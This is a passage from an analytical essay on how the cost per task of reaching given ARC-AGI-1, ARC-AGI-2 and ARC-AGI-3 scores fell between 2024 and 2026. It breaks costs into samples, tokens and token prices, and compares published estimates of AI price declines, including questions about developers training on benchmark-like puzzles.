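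Average human accuracy is a less arbitrary minimum score. Vahdati and colleagues put it at 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2. These people did not solve the Semi-Private tasks under the same conditions as the models, so the comparison is rough. Still, the smaller o3-preview run scored almost exactly 76% on ARC-AGI-1, and DeepSeek's 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 is just above the human average. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first single model in the table to pass 60% on ARC-AGI-2, at $3.64 in February 2026. The cost of reaching 60% fell about 90-fold over the next six months.

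AI costs can also be compared with human pay. When ARC Prize announced the o3-preview results, it said a person would solve an ARC-AGI-1 task for about $5, compared with $27 for the smaller o3-preview run, and predicted that AI would become competitive "within a fairly short timeline". Before the end of 2025, Pang's system and Claude Opus 4.5 both cost less than $5 per task. Vahdati and colleagues use a stricter human figure of $0.30 to $0.60, one or two minutes' pay at the median wage, and argue that even the most efficient leading models cost 20 to 40 times as much as human effort. But they also report that Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.17 per task, which contradicts their claim for that benchmark.

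Comparing scores at a fixed budget avoids having to choose a minimum score. On ARC-AGI-2, models costing about $2 to $2.50 per task scored 2.9% in April 2025 and 37.6% that November. A model costing $1.90 per task scored 52.9% in December, and by April 2026 one costing $1.87 scored 85.0%. These figures don't depend on what o3-preview would have cost, and rounding hardly affects them. But once scores approach 100%, this comparison can't show how much further prices fall, because the score at a fixed budget has little room left to rise.

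## Why the cost fell: fewer attempts, cheaper tokens and training on similar puzzles

In the year after December 2024, the cost of matching o3-preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 fell because systems used far fewer tokens. In the seven months after that, it fell because each token became far cheaper. The two causes can be separated by writing the cost of a task as a product of three factors:

cost per task = samples × tokens per sample × price per token

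A system needs fewer samples when each attempt is more likely to be right, because extra attempts then add little. It uses fewer tokens per sample when the model needs less reasoning to reach an answer. The price per token can fall because the model is smaller or sparse (using only some of its parameters at a time), so each token takes less arithmetic. It can also fall because better chips and serving software produce more tokens per dollar, or because the provider accepts a lower profit margin.

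Training on similar puzzles can lower all three factors at once, because a model with enough practice is right more often on the first try, recognises the rule sooner and can be smaller. Splitting the cost into these factors therefore shows which of them fell, but not whether the saving would carry over to other kinds of problem.

### From 1,024 samples to one or two

The larger o3-preview run used 1,024 samples of about 56,000 tokens each, or 57 million tokens per task. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher for $11.64 per task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Pro* price page lists $168 per million output tokens, so $11.64 buys at most 69,000 output tokens. OpenAI also charges $21 per million input tokens, which lowers the number a little. A 10,000-token prompt would reduce it to 68,000.

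| | o3-preview, larger run | GPT-5.2 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Score on ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| Tokens per task | 57 million | up to 69,000 | up to about 74,000 |
| Price per million output tokens | $80 (borrowed) | $168 | $0.27 |
| Cost per task | $4,560 | $11.64 | $0.02 |

Between the first two systems, the number of billed tokens fell about 820-fold while the price per token doubled, which gives the 390-fold fall in cost. The doubling depends on which model's price one uses for o3-preview. At o1-pro's $600 per million tokens, the price would have fallen 3.6-fold instead, but the fall in tokens would be the same.

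Almost all of that fall came from taking fewer samples. OpenAI caps a GPT-5.2 Pro response at 128,000 tokens, so the 69,000 tokens could fit in a single response, which would be slightly longer than an o3-preview sample. If the model used both attempts the rules allow, each took about 35,000 tokens. The number of samples therefore fell by a factor of 500 to 1,000, while the length of each changed by less than a factor of two.

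GPT-5.2 Pro may still generate several answers in parallel, as SemiAnalysis claimed of o1-pro, without customers being billed for each one separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2*, the price page for the standard model, lists $14 per million output tokens, a twelfth of the Pro price. If the whole twelvefold premium paid for parallel answers, GPT-5.2 Pro would have generated about 830,000 tokens per task. Token use would then have fallen about 70-fold since o3-preview and the price per token nearly sixfold, so fewer samples would still be the main cause of the lower cost.

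ARC Prize called the result a "~390X efficiency improvement in one year" in a post that Willison quotes. Vahdati and colleagues disagree, attributing the fall in cost mainly to less parallel sampling and lower API costs rather than more efficient reasoning. They are right about the sampling, but the list prices do not support their claim about API costs, since the later price of $168 is more than twice the earlier price of $80.

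They also overstate the contrast between sampling and efficiency. OpenAI could not have got this result just by running o3-preview fewer times. With six samples, o3-preview used 335,000 tokens per task and scored 75.7%. GPT-5.2 Pro used about a fifth as many tokens and scored 15 percentage points higher. Repeated sampling became unnecessary because single attempts had become much better, whatever the cause.

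### Cheaper tokens after December 2025

The next fall in cost, by contrast, was 580-fold and came almost entirely from cheaper tokens. Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, gives the model's price as $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. At that price, $0.02 buys about 74,000 output tokens (between 56,000 and 93,000 allowing for rounding), which is close to GPT-5.2 Pro's 69,000. The price per token was about 620 times lower than GPT-5.2 Pro's.

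On ARC-AGI-2, too, the cost per task fell about as much as the price per token: 48-fold, compared with 52-fold. The standard version of GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per task, enough for 136,000 output tokens, and DeepSeek cost $0.04 per task, enough for about 148,000.

Part of the 620-fold difference in cost on ARC-AGI-1 exists because the comparison starts with a premium product instead of the standard GPT-5.2, which scored almost as well on ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025, a customer willing to score about a point lower could have avoided most of the twelvefold difference in token price by using the standard model, without waiting for technical progress.

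The remaining 52-fold difference is between the standard GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. Cheap models existed in 2025, but they failed many of the puzzles. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that GPT-5 Nano, a small model from August 2025, scored 16.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.03 per task, and the larger GPT-5 Mini scored 54.3% at $0.12. A year later, DeepSeek's model scored 89.0% for less than either. Much of the fall in token price is therefore a fall in the price of the cheapest model that can score this well.

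Some of the engineering behind DeepSeek's price is public. The model has 304 billion parameters, which take up 167 gigabytes, according to Willison. That is about 4.4 bits per parameter, compared with 16 in a common uncompressed format, so the chips have much less data to move for each token. DeepSeek also attached a small draft module, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. The module guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one at a time.

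A thin margin may also explain some of the low price. The model's weights are open, so other companies can run it, and DeepSeek can't easily charge much more than the cost of serving it.

### Which savings can continue

Going from 1,024 samples to one cuts the cost by at most a factor of 1,024, and later models can't repeat that saving at the same score on the same test because a system has to make at least one attempt. If GPT-5.2 Pro's cost had fallen another 390-fold through shorter output alone, the model would have had about 180 tokens per task. An answer grid can have 900 cells, so that would have been too few to write out the answers to the largest puzzles.

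The saving can happen again, though, on a harder test or at a higher score. In late 2025, ARC Prize verified a system by the company Poetiq that repeatedly generates, criticises and revises answers using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Chollet and colleagues report that it raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per task. Within weeks, the standard GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% for $1.90 per task without Poetiq's software. A few months later, GPT-5.5 beat the score of Land's combination of models at about a twentieth of the cost.

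Chollet and colleagues predicted that general methods of refining answers would move from outside software into the commercial models themselves, although the systems they had seen so far were specific to one kind of problem. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that one observer objected that Poetiq's method was too, after the company announced 75% on ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.2. Heavy sampling thus tends to achieve a score early and at great expense, and there is a steep one-time drop in cost when the first good model reaches that score without it.

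There is more room to shorten the reasoning, but the length of the answer sets a limit. If each cell and the separator after it take one token each, the largest answer grid takes about 1,800 tokens. A model that now uses 70,000 tokens on such a puzzle could shorten its output about 40-fold at most, and only by giving up nearly all its reasoning. ARC Prize's results for DeepSeek suggest how much accuracy would be lost. Moving from the highest reasoning setting to the lowest reduced its score by 5 points on ARC-AGI-1 and by 15 points on the harder ARC-AGI-2, so buyers can save less this way on harder puzzles.

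The price per token has the most room to keep falling, because it depends on several technologies that are still improving. *Inside AI's Need for Speed* describes promising first tests of Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom for running models. It also reports Nvidia's claim that its routing software, which sends each step of a job to the most suitable model, completed tasks for about a third of what they cost with Claude Opus 4.8 alone. Both companies were describing their own products, and neither result concerns ARC-AGI.

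Prices can also fall because companies accept lower profit margins. *BDH-CQ* (2026), a paper on a small puzzle-solving model, notes that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026. OpenAI had earlier cut the price of o3 by the same percentage. This time the model may have changed too, since ARC Prize lists a version of Luna with that date. After the July cut, Luna cost less per task than DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. Competition like this can push prices down quickly, but once the margin is gone, only lower costs can reduce them further.

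### Small models built for the puzzles

Several developers have built tiny models that only solve ARC puzzles, and their results suggest how much smaller a model could become and still score well.

| System | Parameters | Score | Test and set | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | ARC-AGI-1, public | about $670 in all (implied) |
| NVARC | 0.66 to 8 billion (range for contest entries) | 24% | ARC-AGI-2, Private | $0.20 per task, without preparation |
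| Vakde's transformer | 28 million in an earlier, smaller version | 44% | ARC-AGI-1, public | $0.67 in all |
| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million | about 76% | ARC-AGI-1, public | about $13 in all (estimate) |
| BDH-CQ | 150 million | 29.5% | ARC-AGI-1, public | $0.0007 per task, without training |

The Tiny Recursive Model starts with a rough answer and improves it in up to 16 rounds, using the same small network each time. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, Mithil Vakde says his earlier $2 model was 333 times cheaper, which implies that the Tiny Recursive Model cost about $670. He also disputes its stated size of 7 million parameters, because training adjusts more than 100 million other numbers that represent the individual puzzles.

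Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The 67 cents covers training and answering all 400 public tasks, or about 0.17 cents per task. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports training and testing a model in a little over four hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Cognizant gives no dollar total, but at the $3 per hour that *BDH-CQ* assumes for the newer H200, the work would cost about $13, or 3 cents per task. A faster version scored about 44% in 17 minutes, which would cost 85 cents at the same rate.

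These models have almost no general ability. Cognizant's has a vocabulary of 14 tokens, ten for the colours and four for the layout of the grids, so it can't read a sentence. Its designers also gave it the row and column of every cell, which a language model has to work out from a string of numbers. Vakde's model scored 44% with such help, but 24% when he gave it only each cell's place in the sequence. In Chollet's terms, the designers supplied much of the necessary prior knowledge, and the reported cost doesn't include their work.

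Vakde and Cognizant also trained their models on the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not on the hidden answers. The contest rules allow this, but it makes the cost per task misleading. Vakde's model learns a separate set of numbers for each puzzle, so solving a new one would mean paying for more training. He accepts that dividing the total cost by the number of tasks spreads the training cost over all of them. When he trained on each puzzle separately, the score fell to 20%.

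Most of these scores come from the easier public set. Vahdati and colleagues found that systems with both kinds of score on ARC-AGI-1 scored 10.8 points lower on the Semi-Private set on average, with a median gap of 6.1. A typical gap would put Cognizant's model at 65% to 70% on the Semi-Private set. *BDH-CQ* overlooks this problem when it claims a new record for cost efficiency. It compares its model's public score with the 34.2% that GPT-5.6 Luna reached at its low setting on ARC Prize's official leaderboard. It also compares the cost of renting a chip to run its model with Luna's retail price. By the paper's own calculation, its model was 57 times cheaper than Luna before OpenAI's price cut and 11 times cheaper after it.

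On ARC-AGI-2, Cognizant's model solved about 17% of the tasks, the Tiny Recursive Model 8% and Vakde's 7%. Combining eight separately trained copies of Cognizant's model raised its score only to 22%. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, so the models' built-in knowledge of grids still applied, but it was not enough for the harder rules.

These models prove that a high ARC-AGI-1 score can be cheap without general ability, but not that every cheap score was obtained that way. DeepSeek's general-purpose model costs about as much per ARC-AGI-1 task as Cognizant's and can also write software. On ARC-AGI-2, it costs a fifth of what Chollet and colleagues report for NVARC and scores 61.4% to NVARC's 24%, though the two were tested on different hidden sets. By mid-2026, a developer no longer had to build a special model to solve these puzzles for a few cents.

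### Did the general models practise too?

A general-purpose model may still solve ARC puzzles cheaply because it was trained on similar ones, with the cost of that training spread across all its customers. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview this way, but few developers disclose as much.

Chollet and colleagues found indirect evidence of training on similar puzzles while testing Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize sends each grid as an array of digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. Yet in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC's displays use for those digits. The researchers concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training, and that developers were now overfitting to both grid tests, deliberately or by accident. Keeping test tasks hidden protects against this less than it once did, because a model that can reason a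 little beyond its training data may need to train only on similar tasks to solve the hidden ones.

The colour names are good evidence that the model knew the format, but much weaker evidence about why it scored well. The colour code appears in public software and discussions, so a model could learn it from ordinary web pages without having practised the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues say that they can't measure how much the familiarity helped. Training two otherwise identical models, one with ARC-like puzzles and one without, and comparing their scores and costs would settle the question, but nobody has published that experiment.

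Vakde makes the stronger claim that language models are learning to solve ARC puzzles rather than to reason in general, and that their scores depend largely on how many artificial puzzles their developers use in the last stages of training. His main evidence is that models without this later training still score in the single digits on ARC-AGI-2, and that reasoning models which did well on ARC-AGI-1 did badly on ARC-AGI-2 at first. But the later training also teaches models to reason at length about mathematics and programming, so the low scores of models without it don't show that the ARC puzzles made the difference.

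### What the drop between versions reveals

If a model had only learned ARC-AGI-1, its score should collapse on ARC-AGI-2. Vahdati and colleagues found that scores typically fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3 between the two, whatever method a system used. They attribute the drop to ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combining more steps, 2.7 on average compared with 1.3. The drop has since become much smaller for the best models, according to ARC Prize's *Results* and the earlier figures.

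| Solver | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizant's transformer | September 2026 | about 76% (public) | about 17% | 22% |
| Pang's program library | 2025 | 77.1% | 26.0% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.0% | 37.6% | 47% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 87.5% | 42.4% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 89.0% | 61.4% | 69% |
| Average person | – | 76% | 60% | 79% |
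| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 95.0% | 85.0% | 89% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 97% |

People also score lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on the first test, so a drop alone doesn't prove that a system had merely been trained for the easier one. The foundation designs each new version to be hard for the AI systems of its time, so some drop is almost guaranteed. But the average person keeps 79% of their score, and a system that keeps much less probably relies on something particular to the first test.

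The scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 drop less than people's do from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, which is the best evidence against the claim that these models can solve only ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. They solved ARC-AGI-2 tasks that ARC Prize has never published, so they can't simply have looked up the answers, unless tasks leaked through earlier testing. This evidence is incomplete, however, because by April 2026 developers had had a year to train models on ARC-AGI-2's 1,000 public tasks and on artificial variants of them. The same rise in scores could come from better general reasoning or from practice on the new puzzles.

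The first scores on a new benchmark are easier to interpret, because developers have had little time to prepare for it. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2. A year later, GPT-5.5, which solved 85.0% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, scored 0.43% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The two percentages measure different things, but a score that close to zero means that skill at the grid puzzles helped the model very little with the games.

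The best models have since done far better on the games, but most cheap ones have not. In ARC Prize's list, Grok 4.7, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Mercury 3 Preview all score between 61% and 62% on ARC-AGI-2, almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731. On ARC-AGI-3, the three score 10.05%, 2.82% and 0.17%, respectively. Some of this spread may come from differences in harness, which the list doesn't separate. But because models with nearly equal ARC-AGI-2 scores can differ so much on ARC-AGI-3, the four cents that DeepSeek's model costs per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle can't be taken as the price of solving unfamiliar problems of another kind.

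## How fast prices fall for the same performance on other tests

On tests of science, mathematics and programming, the cost of a given score has typically fallen 5- to 30-fold a year for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can reach it. On ARC-AGI-1, the cost fell about 90-fold a year measured from the smaller o3-preview run and 2,100-fold measured from the larger one. Published estimates for other tests range from less than 2-fold to 900-fold a year, mainly because researchers differed in whether they measured the price per token or per finished task, and in whether they followed the cheapest model or the average one.

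### The price of a token

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published one of the most widely cited estimates of how fast the price per token fell for models that matched an earlier model's score. The estimate covers six tests. One is GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, on which GPT-4 scored 33%. Epoch AI listed each model that matched this score at a lower price than any before it, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price.

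GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, beat its score for $0.12. The price fell 27-fold a year based on the first and last prices alone, or 40-fold a year based on a line fitted to all six models in the series. Across all the tests and scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. On data since January 2024, the median was 200-fold.

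The top of that range appears to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond, a series of only four models over seven months. The price fell 63-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the last model, Phi 4 again, cost 18 times less than the one before it. The line fitted to those seven months gives a yearly rate of about 900-fold. The slowest series seems to be the one for GPT-3.5 Turbo's 68% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the price fell from $2.00 to $0.07 over 19 months. Epoch AI noted that the fastest drops were all recent and doubted that they would persist.

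### Why a cheaper token may not mean a cheaper task

A price per token leaves out how many tokens the model needs. Three invented models show how much this can matter.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | $10 | 2,000 | $0.02 |
| Newer model | $1 | 20,000 | $0.02 |
| Newer model, longer reasoning | $1 | 50,000 | $0.05 |

The newer model's tokens cost a tenth as much, but it uses ten times as many, so the buyer saves nothing. At the longer reasoning setting, the buyer pays two and a half times as much as before. The extra reasoning may improve the answers, but a buyer who was satisfied with the old ones does not benefit from the cheaper tokens.

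This matters less for Epoch AI's 2025 estimate than for later ones, because the cheapest models in its record, such as Phi 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered without long reasoning. On ARC-AGI-1, using the price per token would have caused an error in the other direction. The price per token roughly doubled between o3-preview and GPT-5.2 Pro, on the current estimate, while the cost per task fell 390-fold.

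### The cost of running a whole test

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided the problem by pricing complete test runs. They took the number of tokens each model used on a test from Epoch AI's records and multiplied it by the lowest price per token available at the time. They got those prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.

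For each test they fitted the equation

log(cost of the test) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a gain from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. The coefficient c gives the rate at which the cost changes at a fixed score.

| Test | Annual decline factor, best-value models | 90% interval | Annual decline factor, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
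| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6 |

The best-value models are those that were on the cost-performance frontier when they came out. A careful buyer would choose these models, but counting only them makes prices seem to fall faster, because it excludes every new model that was a worse deal than an old one. For programming, the interval is so wide that the cost might have risen.

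Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, far below Epoch AI's median. They give three reasons for the difference: they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, their data begin a year later and so miss the rapid early price cuts, and they had nearly ten times as many models per test.

The rate also depended on the score. Among models grouped by GPQA Diamond score, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The highest group is the fairer comparison for ARC-AGI-1, because the scores in question had only just become possible in December 2024.

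### Separating better methods from cheaper chips and competition

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to explain why costs fell. They reasoned that competition should keep the price of an open-weight model close to the cost of serving it, so they treated the fall in open-weight prices as technical progress and any faster fall among closed models as a sign of shrinking profit margins. To remove the effect of better hardware, they assumed the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. They attributed the rest to algorithms.

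Their published figures for all models and for open-weight models give a rough version of this calculation:

GPQA Diamond: 5.3 = 1.15 (competition) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.2 (algorithms)

AIME: 11.7 = 2.5 (competition) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.3 (algorithms)

The estimated gain from algorithms is about threefold a year on both tests, but the estimated effect of competition differs. The hardware factor may be slightly too high, because the title of the study cited for it refers to a 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar. Using that factor of 1.3 would raise the estimated algorithmic gain to about 3.5-fold a year.

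A more serious problem is that "algorithms" here means everything left over after the other two factors. That includes sparse models, distillation (training a small model on a large one's answers) and better training data. If developers trained their models on questions resembling those in GPQA Diamond, the saving would count as algorithmic progress. The threefold figure also applies only to the best-value models. Among all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than the assumed gain from hardware alone.

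Over the same period, the cost of a record score on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because record scores took bigger models and longer reasoning. That estimate is based on only five to seven models per test. Epoch AI and Toby Ord disagree about how long such costs last.

### The fall is fastest just after a score is first reached

In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published a second study, *The Plunging Price of Thought*, which also measures the price per task instead of per token. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, it covers five tests of mathematics, science and game skill, with data from 2023. For each date, the researchers took the cheapest model that could reach a given score and counted all the tokens it used. The cost of reaching the same score fell by 47% a quarter on average, or about 13-fold a year.

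The average combines subjects in which costs fell at different rates. Costs fell by 50% to 52% a quarter in mathematics, or 16- to 19-fold a year, and by 39% to 43% a quarter in games, or 7- to 9-fold a year.

The price decline also slowed over time. On average across the five tests, the cost of a score fell by 66% a quarter when a model had first reached it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. As yearly rates, these are about 75-fold and 5-fold. Emberson and Roodman suggest, but did not test, that the first company to reach a score may be able to charge a premium until rivals catch up. If they are right, the early price drop partly reflects lost profits, and as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out, the cost of producing the answers need not have fallen as fast.

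Even the average yearly fall of 13-fold is much faster than the study's historical figures for DNA sequencing (1.84-fold), computing (1.51-fold) and lithium-ion batteries (1.16-fold). These comparisons are loose because the other prices are market prices for more uniform products over much longer periods. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that the computing series stops in 2001 and that Epoch AI extrapolated its AI prices from before 2023.

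### The average price falls much more slowly

Few customers switch to the cheapest adequate model every time one appears. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers to track how prices have changed across the whole market.

Statistical agencies usually measure inflation in software by following the price of the same product over time. With AI models this misses most of the change. Suppose a company sells a model for $10 per million tokens and then launches a much better one, also for $10. Neither product has changed in price, yet customers now get more for their money. Zhu therefore combined scores from 64 tests into a single capability estimate for each model and fitted

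log(price) = constant + b × capability + month effect

The month effects measure how the price per token changes at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell about 1.7-fold a year (0.51 in natural logarithms). The agencies' usual method gave a fall of only 7% a year.

Zhu's estimate for completed tasks is much less certain. He multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, then repeated the analysis. Because the premium buyers pay for capability changes, he estimated it over a moving window of months. The cost per task more than doubled each year with a 7-month window but fell by 38% a year with a 13-month window.

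The sign changes partly because the two results cover different periods. A window must fill with data before it produces its first price movement, so the 7-month series starts in September 2025 and the 13-month series in March 2026. The longer window therefore leaves only four monthly movements before the data end in July. The token counts are another weakness because Artificial Analysis measured them only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu applied those counts to every earlier month, so his data can't show whether a model came to use fewer tokens over time.

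In the first version of the paper, Zhu concluded that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling. He has since withdrawn that claim because the margins of error for tasks all include no change. He now considers it established only that the quality-adjusted price per token fell several times faster than estimated by the usual method. The size of the fall remains uncertain, ranging from about 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold a year depending on how he handles errors in the capability estimates and which tests he includes.

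Zhu's 1.7-fold is compatible with Epoch AI's 13-fold because Zhu gives every model in his sample equal weight, including many that a careful buyer would ignore, while Epoch AI tracks the cheapest. Only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's record of lowest costs appear in Zhu's task data. Models with similar abilities can also differ a good deal in cost. Tunguz (2026) reports that running Artificial Analysis's set of tests cost $3,357 with GPT-5.5 and $4,685 with Claude Opus 4.8, although the two scored within a point of each other.

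The prices businesses actually pay have also fallen more slowly than the best available prices. American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 in September, a 41% drop, according to figures from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending (Fortune, 2026). Some of that drop may come from customers moving to cheaper models, since the leading models' share of use fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September.

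### Why the ARC-AGI decline is at or beyond the fast end

The table shows what an ARC-AGI-1 task in each of the two o3-preview runs would have cost at the end of July 2026 if its price had fallen since December 2024 at each of the rates estimated for the cheapest models.

| Annual decline factor | Source of the rate | Starting from $27 | Starting from $4,560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure | $2.02 | $342 |
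| 10 | Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure | $0.66 | $112 |
| 13 | Epoch AI 2026, average | $0.43 | $73 |
| about 25 | Epoch AI 2026, newly reached scores | $0.15 | $26 |
| 31 | Gundlach and colleagues, highest GPQA Diamond group | $0.11 | $18 |
| 50 | Epoch AI 2025, median price per token | $0.05 | $8.40 |
| 200 | Epoch AI 2025, median since January 2024 | $0.005 | $0.90 |
| | **Actual cost** | **$0.02** | **$0.02** |

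The rate of 25 is the average over the first 19 months, assuming that the quarterly fall slows evenly from 66% to 32% over two years.

The cost of an ARC-AGI-1 task, measured from the smaller run, fell faster than any of the per-task estimates but within the range of the per-token estimates. It fell faster than every estimate of either kind when measured from the larger run. Even if the cost had fallen 200-fold a year, a task would still have cost 90 cents.

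Most of the difference between the two runs is the one-time saving from no longer repeating attempts. The other studies mostly start from the list price of a model run normally, so their estimates include no one-time saving that large.

The puzzles themselves may also make rapid price cuts easier. A computer can check their short, exact answers instantly, so a developer can train a model on its own successful attempts and pass the skill on to a smaller model. Repairing software, as SWE-bench Verified requires, takes many steps, and the model has to repeatedly reread earlier text. Gundlach and colleagues found that this stored text accounts for a significant part of the test's cost. But exact answers can't be the whole explanation, because chess puzzles have them too, and prices fell most slowly for games in Epoch AI's second study.

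Developers' attention to ARC-AGI may matter more. The test offers prize money and a public leaderboard, and companies quote their scores when they launch models, so developers have good reason to train for it. Emberson and Roodman warn that such training could exaggerate the fall in costs on their tests too. Zhu found signs of similar training on six of the nine older tests he could check. Scores on those six changed over the years in a way that differences in general capability didn't explain, as they would if newer models had trained on the questions. Excluding those tests barely changed the ranking of models but slowed the estimated price decline, although under his main method the slowdown was too small to distinguish from chance.

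The ARC-AGI-1 figures also compare two selected results, whereas the averages include slow declines as well as fast ones. Selected pairs from other tests show similarly steep falls. In Epoch AI's second study, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 answered 81% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly at $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall, or at least 80-fold a year. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026) found an even steeper price fall for one level of performance on Artificial Analysis's combined score, which covers programming, science, multi-step office-style work and other tasks. The price fell from $1.22 per task in February 2026 to $0.022 in August, a pace of roughly 3,000-fold a year. The same article puts the usual fall for a given level at about 30-fold over the past year.

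The 90-fold yearly price fall from the smaller o3-preview run is unremarkable compared with other hand-picked pairs. To estimate a typical rate for a newly reached score on another test, a forecaster would do better to start from 25- or 30-fold a year, and from much less for a score that models reached years ago.

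## What the best performance costs on the newest test

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the record on ARC-AGI-3 at about $342 per game, five weeks after DeepSeek's model cut the cost of scoring 89% on ARC-AGI-1 to two cents per puzzle. A harder test starts a new cost curve, because the cost of a score can't be measured until some system reaches it. The first high score on ARC-AGI-3 came about five months after the test's release.

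The score counts only moves in the game, so cost has to be tracked separately. Two models that make identical moves get identical scores, even if one's reasoning cost $5 and the other's cost $500.

### Score and cost from March to September 2026

When ARC Prize released the test, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The early runs cost between $1,000 and $10,000, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The Semi-Private set has 55 games, so a $1,000 run on it costs about $18 per game and a $10,000 run about $182.

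| Model | Harness | Score | Whole run | Per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% | about $10,000 | about $180 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% | over $10,000 | over $180 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | close to $20,000 | about $360 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% | $26,098 | $475 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 | $342 |

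The cost for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from Alberto. ARC Prize gives no cost for Opus 5. ARC Prize had little time, so it tested that model on the games at only one reasoning setting.

Astra's record run cost about 19 times as much as paying a human tester who completed every game. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

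From GPT-5.5 to Astra, the cost of the best score roughly doubled or rose 2.6-fold, depending on the harness, while the score itself rose from almost nothing to almost the maximum. Gundlach and colleagues found that record scores on other tests also became more expensive. But the early ARC-AGI-3 costs may reflect the foundation's budget more than the models. GPT-5.5's run cost about as much as the foundation's $10,000 limit, and Opus 4.8's run exceeded it. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a spending limit for each game in response.

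In the same announcement, ARC Prize said it had changed the instructions for all models to invite them more clearly to pass notes to themselves from one turn to the next. It decided not to retest six earlier models because that would have cost an estimated $40,000, so the first scores in the series may be a little low compared with the later ones.

### Why more reasoning cost less

When ARC Prize ran Astra on the games at six reasoning settings, higher settings mostly used fewer tokens and cost less, whereas on the grid puzzles they usually use more tokens and cost more.

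| Reasoning setting | Standard: score | Standard: cost per game | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
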